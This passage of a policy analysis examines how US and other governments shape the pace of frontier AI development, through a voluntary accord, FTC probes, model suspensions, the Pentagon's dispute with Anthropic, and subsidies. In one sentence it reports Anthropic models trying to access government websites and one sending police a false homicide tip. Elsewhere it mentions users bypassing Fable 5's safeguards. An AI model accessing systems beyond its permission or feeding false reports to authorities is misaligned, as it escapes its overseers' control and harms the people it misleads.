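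The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It could do this fairly easily if a company claimed to have an auditor but didn't. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove, because a company can have serious controls that fail once. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order and can then seek fines if the company violates it. A fine that could come several years later may not deter a developer that expects a decisive lead within a year.

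Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to use phrases such as "will aim to". A company that never signed an accord can't be sued for breaking it, although the FTC can still pursue the company for unfair practices. In Han and colleagues' model, the freedom not to sign is an advantage when the risk is low, because it lets innovation continue. When the risk is high, developers in the model choose to pledge, but real developers might not, since they don't bear most of the damage from a disaster.

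The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, before the accord, so the investigation was not a response to a broken promise under it. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents, according to CBS News. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials fits an inquiry into whether the companies' safety claims were misleading.

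Some incidents became public only after the signing. In October, Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and that one had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. The signatories had promised controls to prevent unintended access to computer systems. Whether these incidents could support a case under the accord depends on when they happened and what controls Anthropic had in place.

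The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents acting on their instructions in cybersecurity tests hack someone, though he has warned against safety rules that protect established companies. He is a vice chair of the White House task force, which, according to Baker Botts, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Liability for hacking could give developers a stronger reason to delay a risky test than a promise to appoint an auditor does, because they would owe more if the test caused more damage. By early December 2026, the FTC's investigation had led to no publicly reported penalty against either company.

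### Pace or procedure

None of the accord's four layers sets a waiting period, limits a model's capability or requires a developer to stop training when an audit finds a problem. Its restraints are mainly procedural. It could still delay a model if an auditor found a serious fault shortly before release and the board insisted on repairing it first. An audit adds no time if it takes place while engineers are still training and testing the model and it finds nothing new.

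A draft of the June 2026 executive order gave the government 90 days for a voluntary review of new models, but the final version gave it 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The accord does not specify a number of days for review. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

Companies can go further than they have promised. In November, Anthropic decided to postpone a training run and to wait 14 days before using new models internally, though the accord required neither. Fear of future law may have contributed, but Anthropic was also asking for binding rules, which a company would not do if it only wanted to prevent them. The accord's effect would be clearer if an outside auditor's report led a signatory to postpone a model it had been ready to release.

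## Orders and penalties aimed at a single developer

Officials can also act against one developer without making a rule for the rest. A general rule sets the penalty for particular conduct in advance and applies to every company in the same position, while a discretionary order lets officials choose the company, the terms and the end date case by case. The US government took discretionary action against Anthropic in two separate disputes in 2026. From February it penalised the company for limiting what the military could do with its models. In June it restricted two Anthropic models because officials doubted their safeguards.

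### Why a credible order can be a poor guide

A threat to issue a discretionary order is credible because an official can issue one by letter, without a vote or a long procedure. Such an order also harms the government less than a measure against the whole industry, since the blocked developer's customers can switch to a rival.

But a threat changes what developers do only if their conduct affects their chance of being penalised. In the two-developer example, a fine of 10 with a 50% chance of being imposed stopped the race. That assumed that officials would never fine a developer that held back. Suppose they sometimes do, because they misjudge its model or dislike the company. The deterrent is then the fine multiplied by the difference between the two chances:

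| Chance of a fine for going fast | Chance of a fine for holding back | Deterrent | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5 | Both hold back |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5 | Each holds back only if it is confident that its rival will |
| 50% | 40% | 1 | Both go fast |

The threat to penalise developers for going fast is equally credible in all three rows, but it fails in the last row because caution gives them almost no protection. Publishing the reasons for a penalty can help by showing other developers how the penalised company could have avoided it.

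### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a private letter from the Commerce Department. The department now required it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the measure as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

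Officials believed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that satisfying the White House on this point was the key to ending the controls. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the measure as temporary. In a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), he said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release "as soon as possible". This was close to a public promise to lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the problem, but Sacks did not guarantee it.

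In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed the need for these measures. It complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the reported weakness narrow and argued that other companies' public models offered the same level of capability. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all frontier developers.

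On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The safeguard also refused harmless requests more often.

Anthropic gave several undertakings too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds a duty to report malicious activity. Anthropic listed four commitments of its own:

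1. Give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
2. Tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
3. Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much danger the suspension removed. If other models could do the same things, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use one of them instead. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials could reply that those safeguards blocked access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities, so even a small gap was worth closing before someone found a larger one. Outsiders can't settle this from a private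 letter and one company's account of the tests.

The order affected who could use the models, though its effect on frontier development is less clear. It did not forbid training, but Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the models without permission, which may have slowed work on successor models.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Restricting one developer gives its rivals a chance to gain ground, but the government soon sought to restrict OpenAI as well. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

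OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 partners took part and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI described this more mildly in its announcement, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company planned a general release within weeks. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and businesses.

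Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen the government take a competitor's product off the market, so it could reasonably have expected an order if it refused.

Only part of the restriction was due to the request. OpenAI had shown the model to officials over the previous month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI did not publish its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much delay the request added.

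### A voluntary review after a compulsory order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because these partners would get the model first.

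The earlier draft, with its 90-day review, was also voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical apart from the length of the review. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Sacks had called the president that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft. Trump explained that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the draft.

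In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded that a 90-day delay would put a developer that took part at a real disadvantage in a fast race against one that didn't. They still thought the delay was worth accepting, because without a settled process officials would make deals case by case and would probably overreach once a serious threat appeared. The paper was published 17 days before the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic's account of the suspension fits their prediction, but the government's does not, since officials presented the suspension as a response to a specific weakness.

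The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. That disclaimer did not limit the Commerce Department's separate power over exports. Critics had already disagreed about how voluntary the scheme was. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wrote of a "continuing fiction" of voluntarism. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the scheme "voluntary in form" and pointed to the classified tests and the review period that the government would manage.

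Whether a developer should join depends on how much of the review overlaps with work it would do anyway. Suppose the review takes 30 days and 25 of them coincide with the developer's own testing, so joining adds five days of delay. If refusing makes a 19-day suspension more likely by over 26 percentage points (5/19), joining is the better choice. If a day of suspension does twice as much harm as a day of delay, because customers have already built the model into their work, the threshold falls to about 13 points. But if none of the review overlaps and the two kinds of day are equally harmful, joining adds 30 days of delay, which is worse than even a certain 19-day suspension.

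Joining also has to reduce the risk of an order, and Anthropic's experience gives reason to doubt that it does. The company tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch and still received the letter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's other dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not speed. The Department of War had used Claude since 2024 and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

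On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws, which split the litigation over it between two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

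In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it due process (fair notice and a chance to respond). Her final ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to MeriTalk, she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

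The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

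The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" and, on the majority's reading, requires no malice. The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, whereas the majority in Washington thought the government made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term.

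Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force, so defence contractors may still have to remove Anthropic's products from covered work.

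The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that it shouldn't depend on a supplier that can veto lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, and objects that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. That concern justifies buying from someone else, but it is a weaker justification for barring contractors from unrelated business with the company, because that goes beyond protecting military operations and punishes the company.

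### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. The authority acted under urgent powers and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response.

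In April the authority published a list of changes that would end the suspension. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

Each suspension took effect before the company could respond and ended after the company made changes. But the Italian authority relied on a privacy law that already applied to every company, and it published its objections and conditions, which other developers could use to check their own products. Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's list of undertakings are much less useful for this because neither defines how strong a safeguard must be.

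The Italian order delayed Italians' access to ChatGPT but had no visible effect on the training of new models. OpenAI changed its notices and forms, not the capability of its models, and it kept ChatGPT running in most other countries during the suspension.

### Whether such orders deter hasty releases

OpenAI's limited launch is the best evidence that the June suspension made another developer more cautious, but it is weak evidence because officials had asked OpenAI directly.

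Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and released it there a month later. The Italian case may have made Google more willing to wait, but the Irish regulator's questions are enough to explain the delay.

Fable 5 was also an odd choice of example if the aim was to punish haste. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, and it reports thousands of hours of testing with governments and outside experts. A rival might conclude that more testing would not have prevented the order, as in the last row of the table. The government's supporters could answer that the amount of effort doesn't matter if the safeguards still have a gap, and that developers learned from the order to look harder for gaps.

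The suspension was also short. Suppose a developer can launch 30 days earlier by cutting its testing, and this raises its chance of a 19-day suspension by 50 percentage points. It gains 30 days and loses 9.5 on average. Hurrying is still worthwhile unless a day of suspension harms the developer more than three times as much as a day of delay. A sudden withdrawal may well do that much harm if business customers stop trusting the developer. A developer might also fear that the next suspension will last longer, since officials can set a different end date each time.

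Such orders also place few limits on training and internal use, so a developer could delay its products while continuing its research at the same speed.

### Whether they teach developers to please officials

A developer that fears a discretionary order can try to avoid it by making its models safer or by improving its relations with the officials who issue orders. Suppose an order would cost the developer 100 and has a 30% chance of being issued. Spending 10 on safeguards lowers the chance to 25%, which reduces the expected cost by 5. Spending 10 on goodwill lowers it to 15%, which reduces the expected cost by 15. A company that cares only about profit will spend the money on goodwill. Under a rule with a published test, officials' opinion of the company would matter less and safety work would be worth more.

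Some of Anthropic's undertakings fit this prediction. The company offered computing power and staff for research on shared government priorities, which goes beyond repairing a safeguard. But these offers may also make models safer, and the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the suspension.

The government's treatment of OpenAI offers partial evidence on whether officials restrict dangerous models or companies they dislike. The earlier order against Anthropic fits both explanations, because the company had both a powerful model and a quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI had no such quarrel. Suppose observers first thought the two explanations equally likely, and that officials had an 80% chance of restricting GPT-5.6 under the first and a 20% chance under the second. The request to OpenAI would then raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to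 80%, which should make developers more willing to spend on safeguards. Still, OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic an order afterwards, so a company's standing with officials may have influenced how they acted, even if it didn't determine whether they acted.

Neither company became entirely compliant. OpenAI criticised the approval process on the day it agreed to it. Anthropic continued its lawsuits against the Pentagon while it negotiated with the Commerce Department. In its statement on the withdrawal, it asked for orders like this one to be replaced by a statutory power to block unsafe models.

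The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence of pressure to please the government. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. The government penalised Anthropic in February over limits it considered too strict, and in June over safeguards it considered too weak. A developer could avoid both penalties by guarding its models closely against outsiders while placing few limits on the government. That might delay some public releases, but it would remove a check on military use.

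### Emergency powers and due process

Critics of both actions against Anthropic object that the decision came before the reasons. The Commerce Department's letter took effect immediately and, by Anthropic's account, contained no specific evidence. Hegseth announced the Pentagon's designation four days before he made the formal determination, a sequence the former officials called "the hallmark of pretext". If a company doesn't know the case against it, it can't correct a mistake, and its rivals can't learn from the outcome.

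The argument for emergency power is that some dangers could cause harm before a hearing ends. Suppose suspending a model does 1 unit of harm a day to its users and developer, while leaving it available carries a 0.5% daily chance of an attack that would do 500 units of harm. The expected harm from an attack is 2.5 units a day, so delaying the suspension for a ten-day hearing would add a net 15 units of expected harm. But if attackers could do four fifths of that damage with other models, the suspension would prevent only 0.5 units a day, less than the harm it does. Officials therefore need some evidence about what attackers could do with other models, even when they must act quickly.

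Urgency can also lead courts to excuse too much. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required before a designation, but held that this had not affected the outcome. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, and was not persuaded by the government's continued use of Anthropic's models after the designation. If a supplier is too dangerous for the ordinary procedure, the government should explain why it keeps using the supplier's product.

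A government could keep the power to issue an order before giving its reasons, but face a deadline for giving them. For example, an order could lapse after 14 days unless officials gave the company written evidence and a chance to answer it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its controls on Fable 5 by 26 June or let them end.

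## Subsidies, contracts and relief from rules

Governments can reward developers as well as punish them. The main benefits they can offer are:

- money, through grants, cheap loans or tax credits;
- computing power, through free time on public machines or vouchers for commercial ones;
- purchase contracts, in which an agency agrees to buy a developer's services;
- land and permits for data centres and their power supply;
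- protection from lawsuits or regulation, such as a cap on damages or a temporary waiver.

A developer receives an unconditional benefit no matter how carefully it behaves. Most unconditional benefits speed up development by making models cheaper to train and run. A developer receives a conditional benefit only if it does something specific, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, so the benefit can compensate the developer for delay.

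### The price of delay

In the earlier two-developer example, a cash grant that both receive regardless of what they do adds the same amount to every payoff, so it doesn't change their choices. Cheap computing favors speed, because a developer that goes fast uses more of it. If it is worth 2 to a fast developer and 1 to one that holds back, it acts as a bonus of 1 for going fast.

A reward for holding back has the same thresholds as a penalty for going fast, 2 and 4, and it makes both developers hold back for certain only if it is above 4. The government never has to collect a fine that deters both developers, but it would have to pay each of them slightly more than 4 for holding back, or slightly more than 8 in total.

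The government could halve this bill by promising a developer that holds back slightly more than 2 if its rival also holds back, and slightly more than 4 if its rival goes fast. Holding back would still be each developer's best choice whatever its rival did, so both would hold back and the government would pay each only the smaller sum. The larger sum insures a careful developer against a rival overtaking it.

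Paying developers to delay is harder in practice because the government doesn't know their real schedules. If a model would have been two months late anyway, payment for a three-month delay buys only one extra month. Developers that expect such payments could also announce early dates they never meant to meet.

### Paying for effort or results

Economists call payment for effort "push" funding and payment for results "pull" funding. A government uses push funding when it pays safety researchers' salaries, since it pays even if they find nothing. It uses pull funding when it pays only for a model that independent testers can't misuse.

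Push funding helps developers that can't finance the work themselves, but officials have to guess whose work will succeed. Pull funding leaves that guess to the developers, but it requires a measurable result, and a developer might train its model to pass the test without making it safer in other ways. A prize for the first developer to succeed also encourages haste. Developers have much less reason to hurry if each one is paid for meeting the standard, whenever it does so.

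### The Chicago model

Some benefits can have unexpected effects when companies are racing each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI's arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm no matter which one causes it.

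Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend more of it on speed, which makes doom more likely. The paper also identifies a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's own account, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the race, so it might as well stay and hope to win.

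Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises that chance if there are more.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Each firm spends a share *z* of its resources on speed, and if it wins, the chance of doom is also *z*. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 10. Firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI with ordinary resources, and one year with ten times as much. Let *m* be the discount rate divided by the annual rate at which such a firm would succeed, which is 1 with ordinary resources and 0.1 with ample ones. With *n* identical firms, none of them gains by changing its share when

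*m* + (*n* − 1 − 4*m*)*z* − (3*n* − 1)*z*² = 0.

This gives the following chances of doom when AGI arrives:

| Number of firms | Ordinary resources | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

The critical number of firms here is three. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, and ample resources bring that gain closer. Staying in the race is then worth more to each firm, so both have less reason to take risks to end it quickly. If ten firms are racing, each expects to lose from AGI, and ample resources bring the loss closer whatever any one of them does. That makes staying in the race worth less, so each firm takes more risk to win it now.

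If a government cut the resources of two well-funded firms to a tenth, it would raise the chance of doom from 21% to 24%. Merging ten firms with ordinary resources into two with the same total resources would lower it from 29% to 22%, and doubling the resources of those two would lower it further to 21%. Dziuda recommends having fewer competitors and giving them more support, so that they can work on both safety and capability.

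Support that makes AGI safer can also make it arrive sooner. In the example, giving two firms ten times the resources shortens the average wait for AGI from 21 years to just over two. The chance of doom within five years rises from 5% to 19%, even though AGI is safer when it comes. A government that wants time to prepare might reasonably prefer the firms to have fewer resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare. UChicago Harris adds that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Whether it does may depend on what they would gain from its success. Suppose a public project with the same resources as each of the two well-funded firms joins them and spends only 10% of those resources on speed. If its success brings the firms nothing, they raise their spending on speed from 21% to 23%. The chance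 of doom still falls slightly, to 20%, because the careful project sometimes wins. If its success is worth 5 to each firm, perhaps because it shares its methods, they lower their spending on speed to 20% and the chance of doom falls to 18%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) used a different model and also found that each developer races harder when there are more developers. By contrast, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can hasten deployment but can also delay it, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Reducing the number of firms might then remove a reason to wait.

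### Cheaper computing

The effect of computing subsidies is similarly ambiguous. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the computing spent on it, raised to the power *β*. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to safety computing raised to the power *α*, divided by performance raised to the power *θ*. If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so they improve only if *α* is greater than *θβ*.

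Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling its computing raises that chance to 83% if *θ* is 0.5, but lowers it to 77% if *θ* is 1.5, because better models are then much harder to make safe. For identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for frontier models.

A large enough subsidy for only one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the winner can be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping a weaker one catch up, because close rivals cut corners on safety.

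In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a race chose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead. Supporting the leader could therefore make other developers more reckless, unless they give up. Companies may not behave like participants in an experiment, but a government that subsidises one developer should also watch what the others do.

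### Rewards for safe developers

Rewards can avoid some of these problems if they go only to developers that behave safely. In the follow-up study in which Han and colleagues tested punishment, they also let careful developers reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. A reward raises the recipient's speed by *g* and lowers the giver's by *k*. In a short race, developers that give rewards prevail over unsafe ones when the chance of disaster exceeds

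1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*),

where *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer and a safe one moves at speed 1. If *s* is 1.5, this threshold is 78% when the reward costs as much speed as it gives. It falls to 67% when *g* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, and to 44% when *g* is 3 and *k* is 1.5.

Developers that reward others for caution remain rare, because a careful developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none. They still help caution spread, because they displace unsafe developers before careful developers that give no rewards displace them. At intermediate levels of risk, where developers race even though it is against their common interest, punishment usually works at least as well as rewards. Rewards work better there only when they take a lot from the giver but are worth much more to the recipient. When the risk is low, rewards do not hold back useful innovation as strong punishment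 does.

These rewards make safe development faster. With *g* at 3 and *k* at 1.5, two developers that reward each other move at speed 2.5, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe developer, so the race becomes safer and ends sooner. A government that wants delay for its own sake would need to reward developers with something other than speed, such as money they can't easily turn into a faster launch.

In the model, rivals provide the rewards, but a government could provide them without slowing any developer down. If it raised every safe developer's speed by 0.25, the threshold would fall from 78% to 72%. With an increase of more than 0.5, safe developers would be faster than unsafe ones, and caution would spread at any level of risk. This would work only if officials could tell which developers were safe and unsafe developers could not buy the same advantage elsewhere, and large companies can already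 buy most kinds of computing.

### A binding promise to buy vaccines

A promised reward changes a developer's plans only if the developer expects to receive it. Vaccine makers face this problem when they decide whether to build factories for poor countries. Suppose a factory costs 100, the doses cost another 50 to make, and buyers value them at 200. Before the factory exists, buyers would promise to pay 160. Once it exists, they can push the price down to 120, because the maker would rather accept this than leave the factory idle. The maker would then lose 30, so it won't build the factory if it foresees this.

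*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses a solution to this "hold-up" problem, the advance market commitment, in which donors bind themselves to purchase terms before the supplier invests.

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, ran the scheme. Its *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists $635 million from Italy, $485 million from Britain and $200 million from Canada, with the rest from Russia, Norway and the foundation. The World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet and passed them to Gavi under fixed terms. The commitment began with a legal agreement dated 12 June 2009, according to Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement*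 (2011).

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who advised on the design, describe it in *Advance Market Commitments*. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. Each manufacturer's share of the fund equalled its promised share of the projected need for 200 million doses a year. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, which earned each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses. Because the money depended on promised annual supply, a company with a small factory couldn't collect the whole fund by selling doses over many years.

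By 2016, annual distribution of the pneumococcal vaccines exceeded 160 million doses. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives, but concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. Coverage of two vaccines can differ for many other reasons, and Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* notes that other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped.

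The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the problem was its price, not a lack of research. MSF calculates that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and says that shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Kremer and colleagues reply that if the price had been too low to attract manufacturers, the lives lost would have far outweighed the money saved, though they accept that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on the vaccines in development. It found that supply and uptake rose faster, though demand might have been high anyway.

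The commitment therefore seems to have done more to expand production of nearly finished products than to bring new ones forward. It also protected companies with contracts better than those still hoping for one. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute of India signed its first contract. The institute had won a $75 million share, but later entrants could no longer compete for the remaining money.

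A government could use the same device to reward AI safety. For example, it could put money in a trust and promise to buy services from any developer whose model passes specified security tests within three years. Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money for later suppliers weakens the incentive to be first. This is a drawback when a vaccine is urgent, but it would help a government that wants to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, likewise finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first.

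Such a promise would be harder for the American government to make than for a foundation. Invest in Results points out that many governments, including that of the United States, can't legally commit to purchases many years ahead without special legislation. If the government only announces future contracts, the next Congress can refuse to fund them.

### What governments have given AI developers

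By July 2025 the US Department of Defense, now the Department of War, had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for models useful to national security. The contracts did not pay for slower releases. The full value of one contract is slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts may matter more for the customers they attract, since a company that satisfies the military can advertise its reliability to others.

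Federal support for data centres is also tied to size more than to safety. Trump's July 2025 order covers, among others, projects with at least $500 million in committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. It offers faster permits and access to federal land, and allows for loans, grants and tax incentives. Trump again backed data centre construction on the day of the White House Accord in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The accord does not require companies to pass its audits before they receive land and permits, though such a condition would have given them a reason to comply.

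Chinese cities subsidise computing directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing allocates 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to firms that provide large AI models as a service. Shenzhen's programme is worth 500 million yuan a year (about $70 million) and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs. In February 2025, the European Union announced a larger plan, a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. The €20 billion was a target that included private money, so the public subsidy is smaller.

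Governments can also withhold a benefit, as Texas did in August 2026 when it paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this can delay new data centres, but developers can still train models on the chips they already have or build in another state. It would delay a frontier model only if the developer needed one of the delayed sites and couldn't find a substitute in time.

### The pace without public support

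Private companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. If the total is $400 billion, the four defence contracts at their full value equal 0.2% of that. Developers would almost certainly have built their models at nearly the same speed without the contracts.

Permits and electricity may matter more than money, because a rich company can't always buy them. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is ready but waits six months for electricity. If capital costs 10% a year, the wait costs $500 million in financing, more than twice the ceiling of a defence contract. A permit that ends the wait is valuable to the company, even though it costs the government very little. A government could therefore get more restraint by offering permits than by offering cash, if it were willing to refuse permits.

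Small subsidies can also affect the pace by keeping a weaker developer in business. A start-up that would otherwise have closed may survive if Shenzhen pays half of its computing costs. In the Chicago model, the extra competitor leads the others to spend more on speed, so a small subsidy could have a disproportionately large effect.

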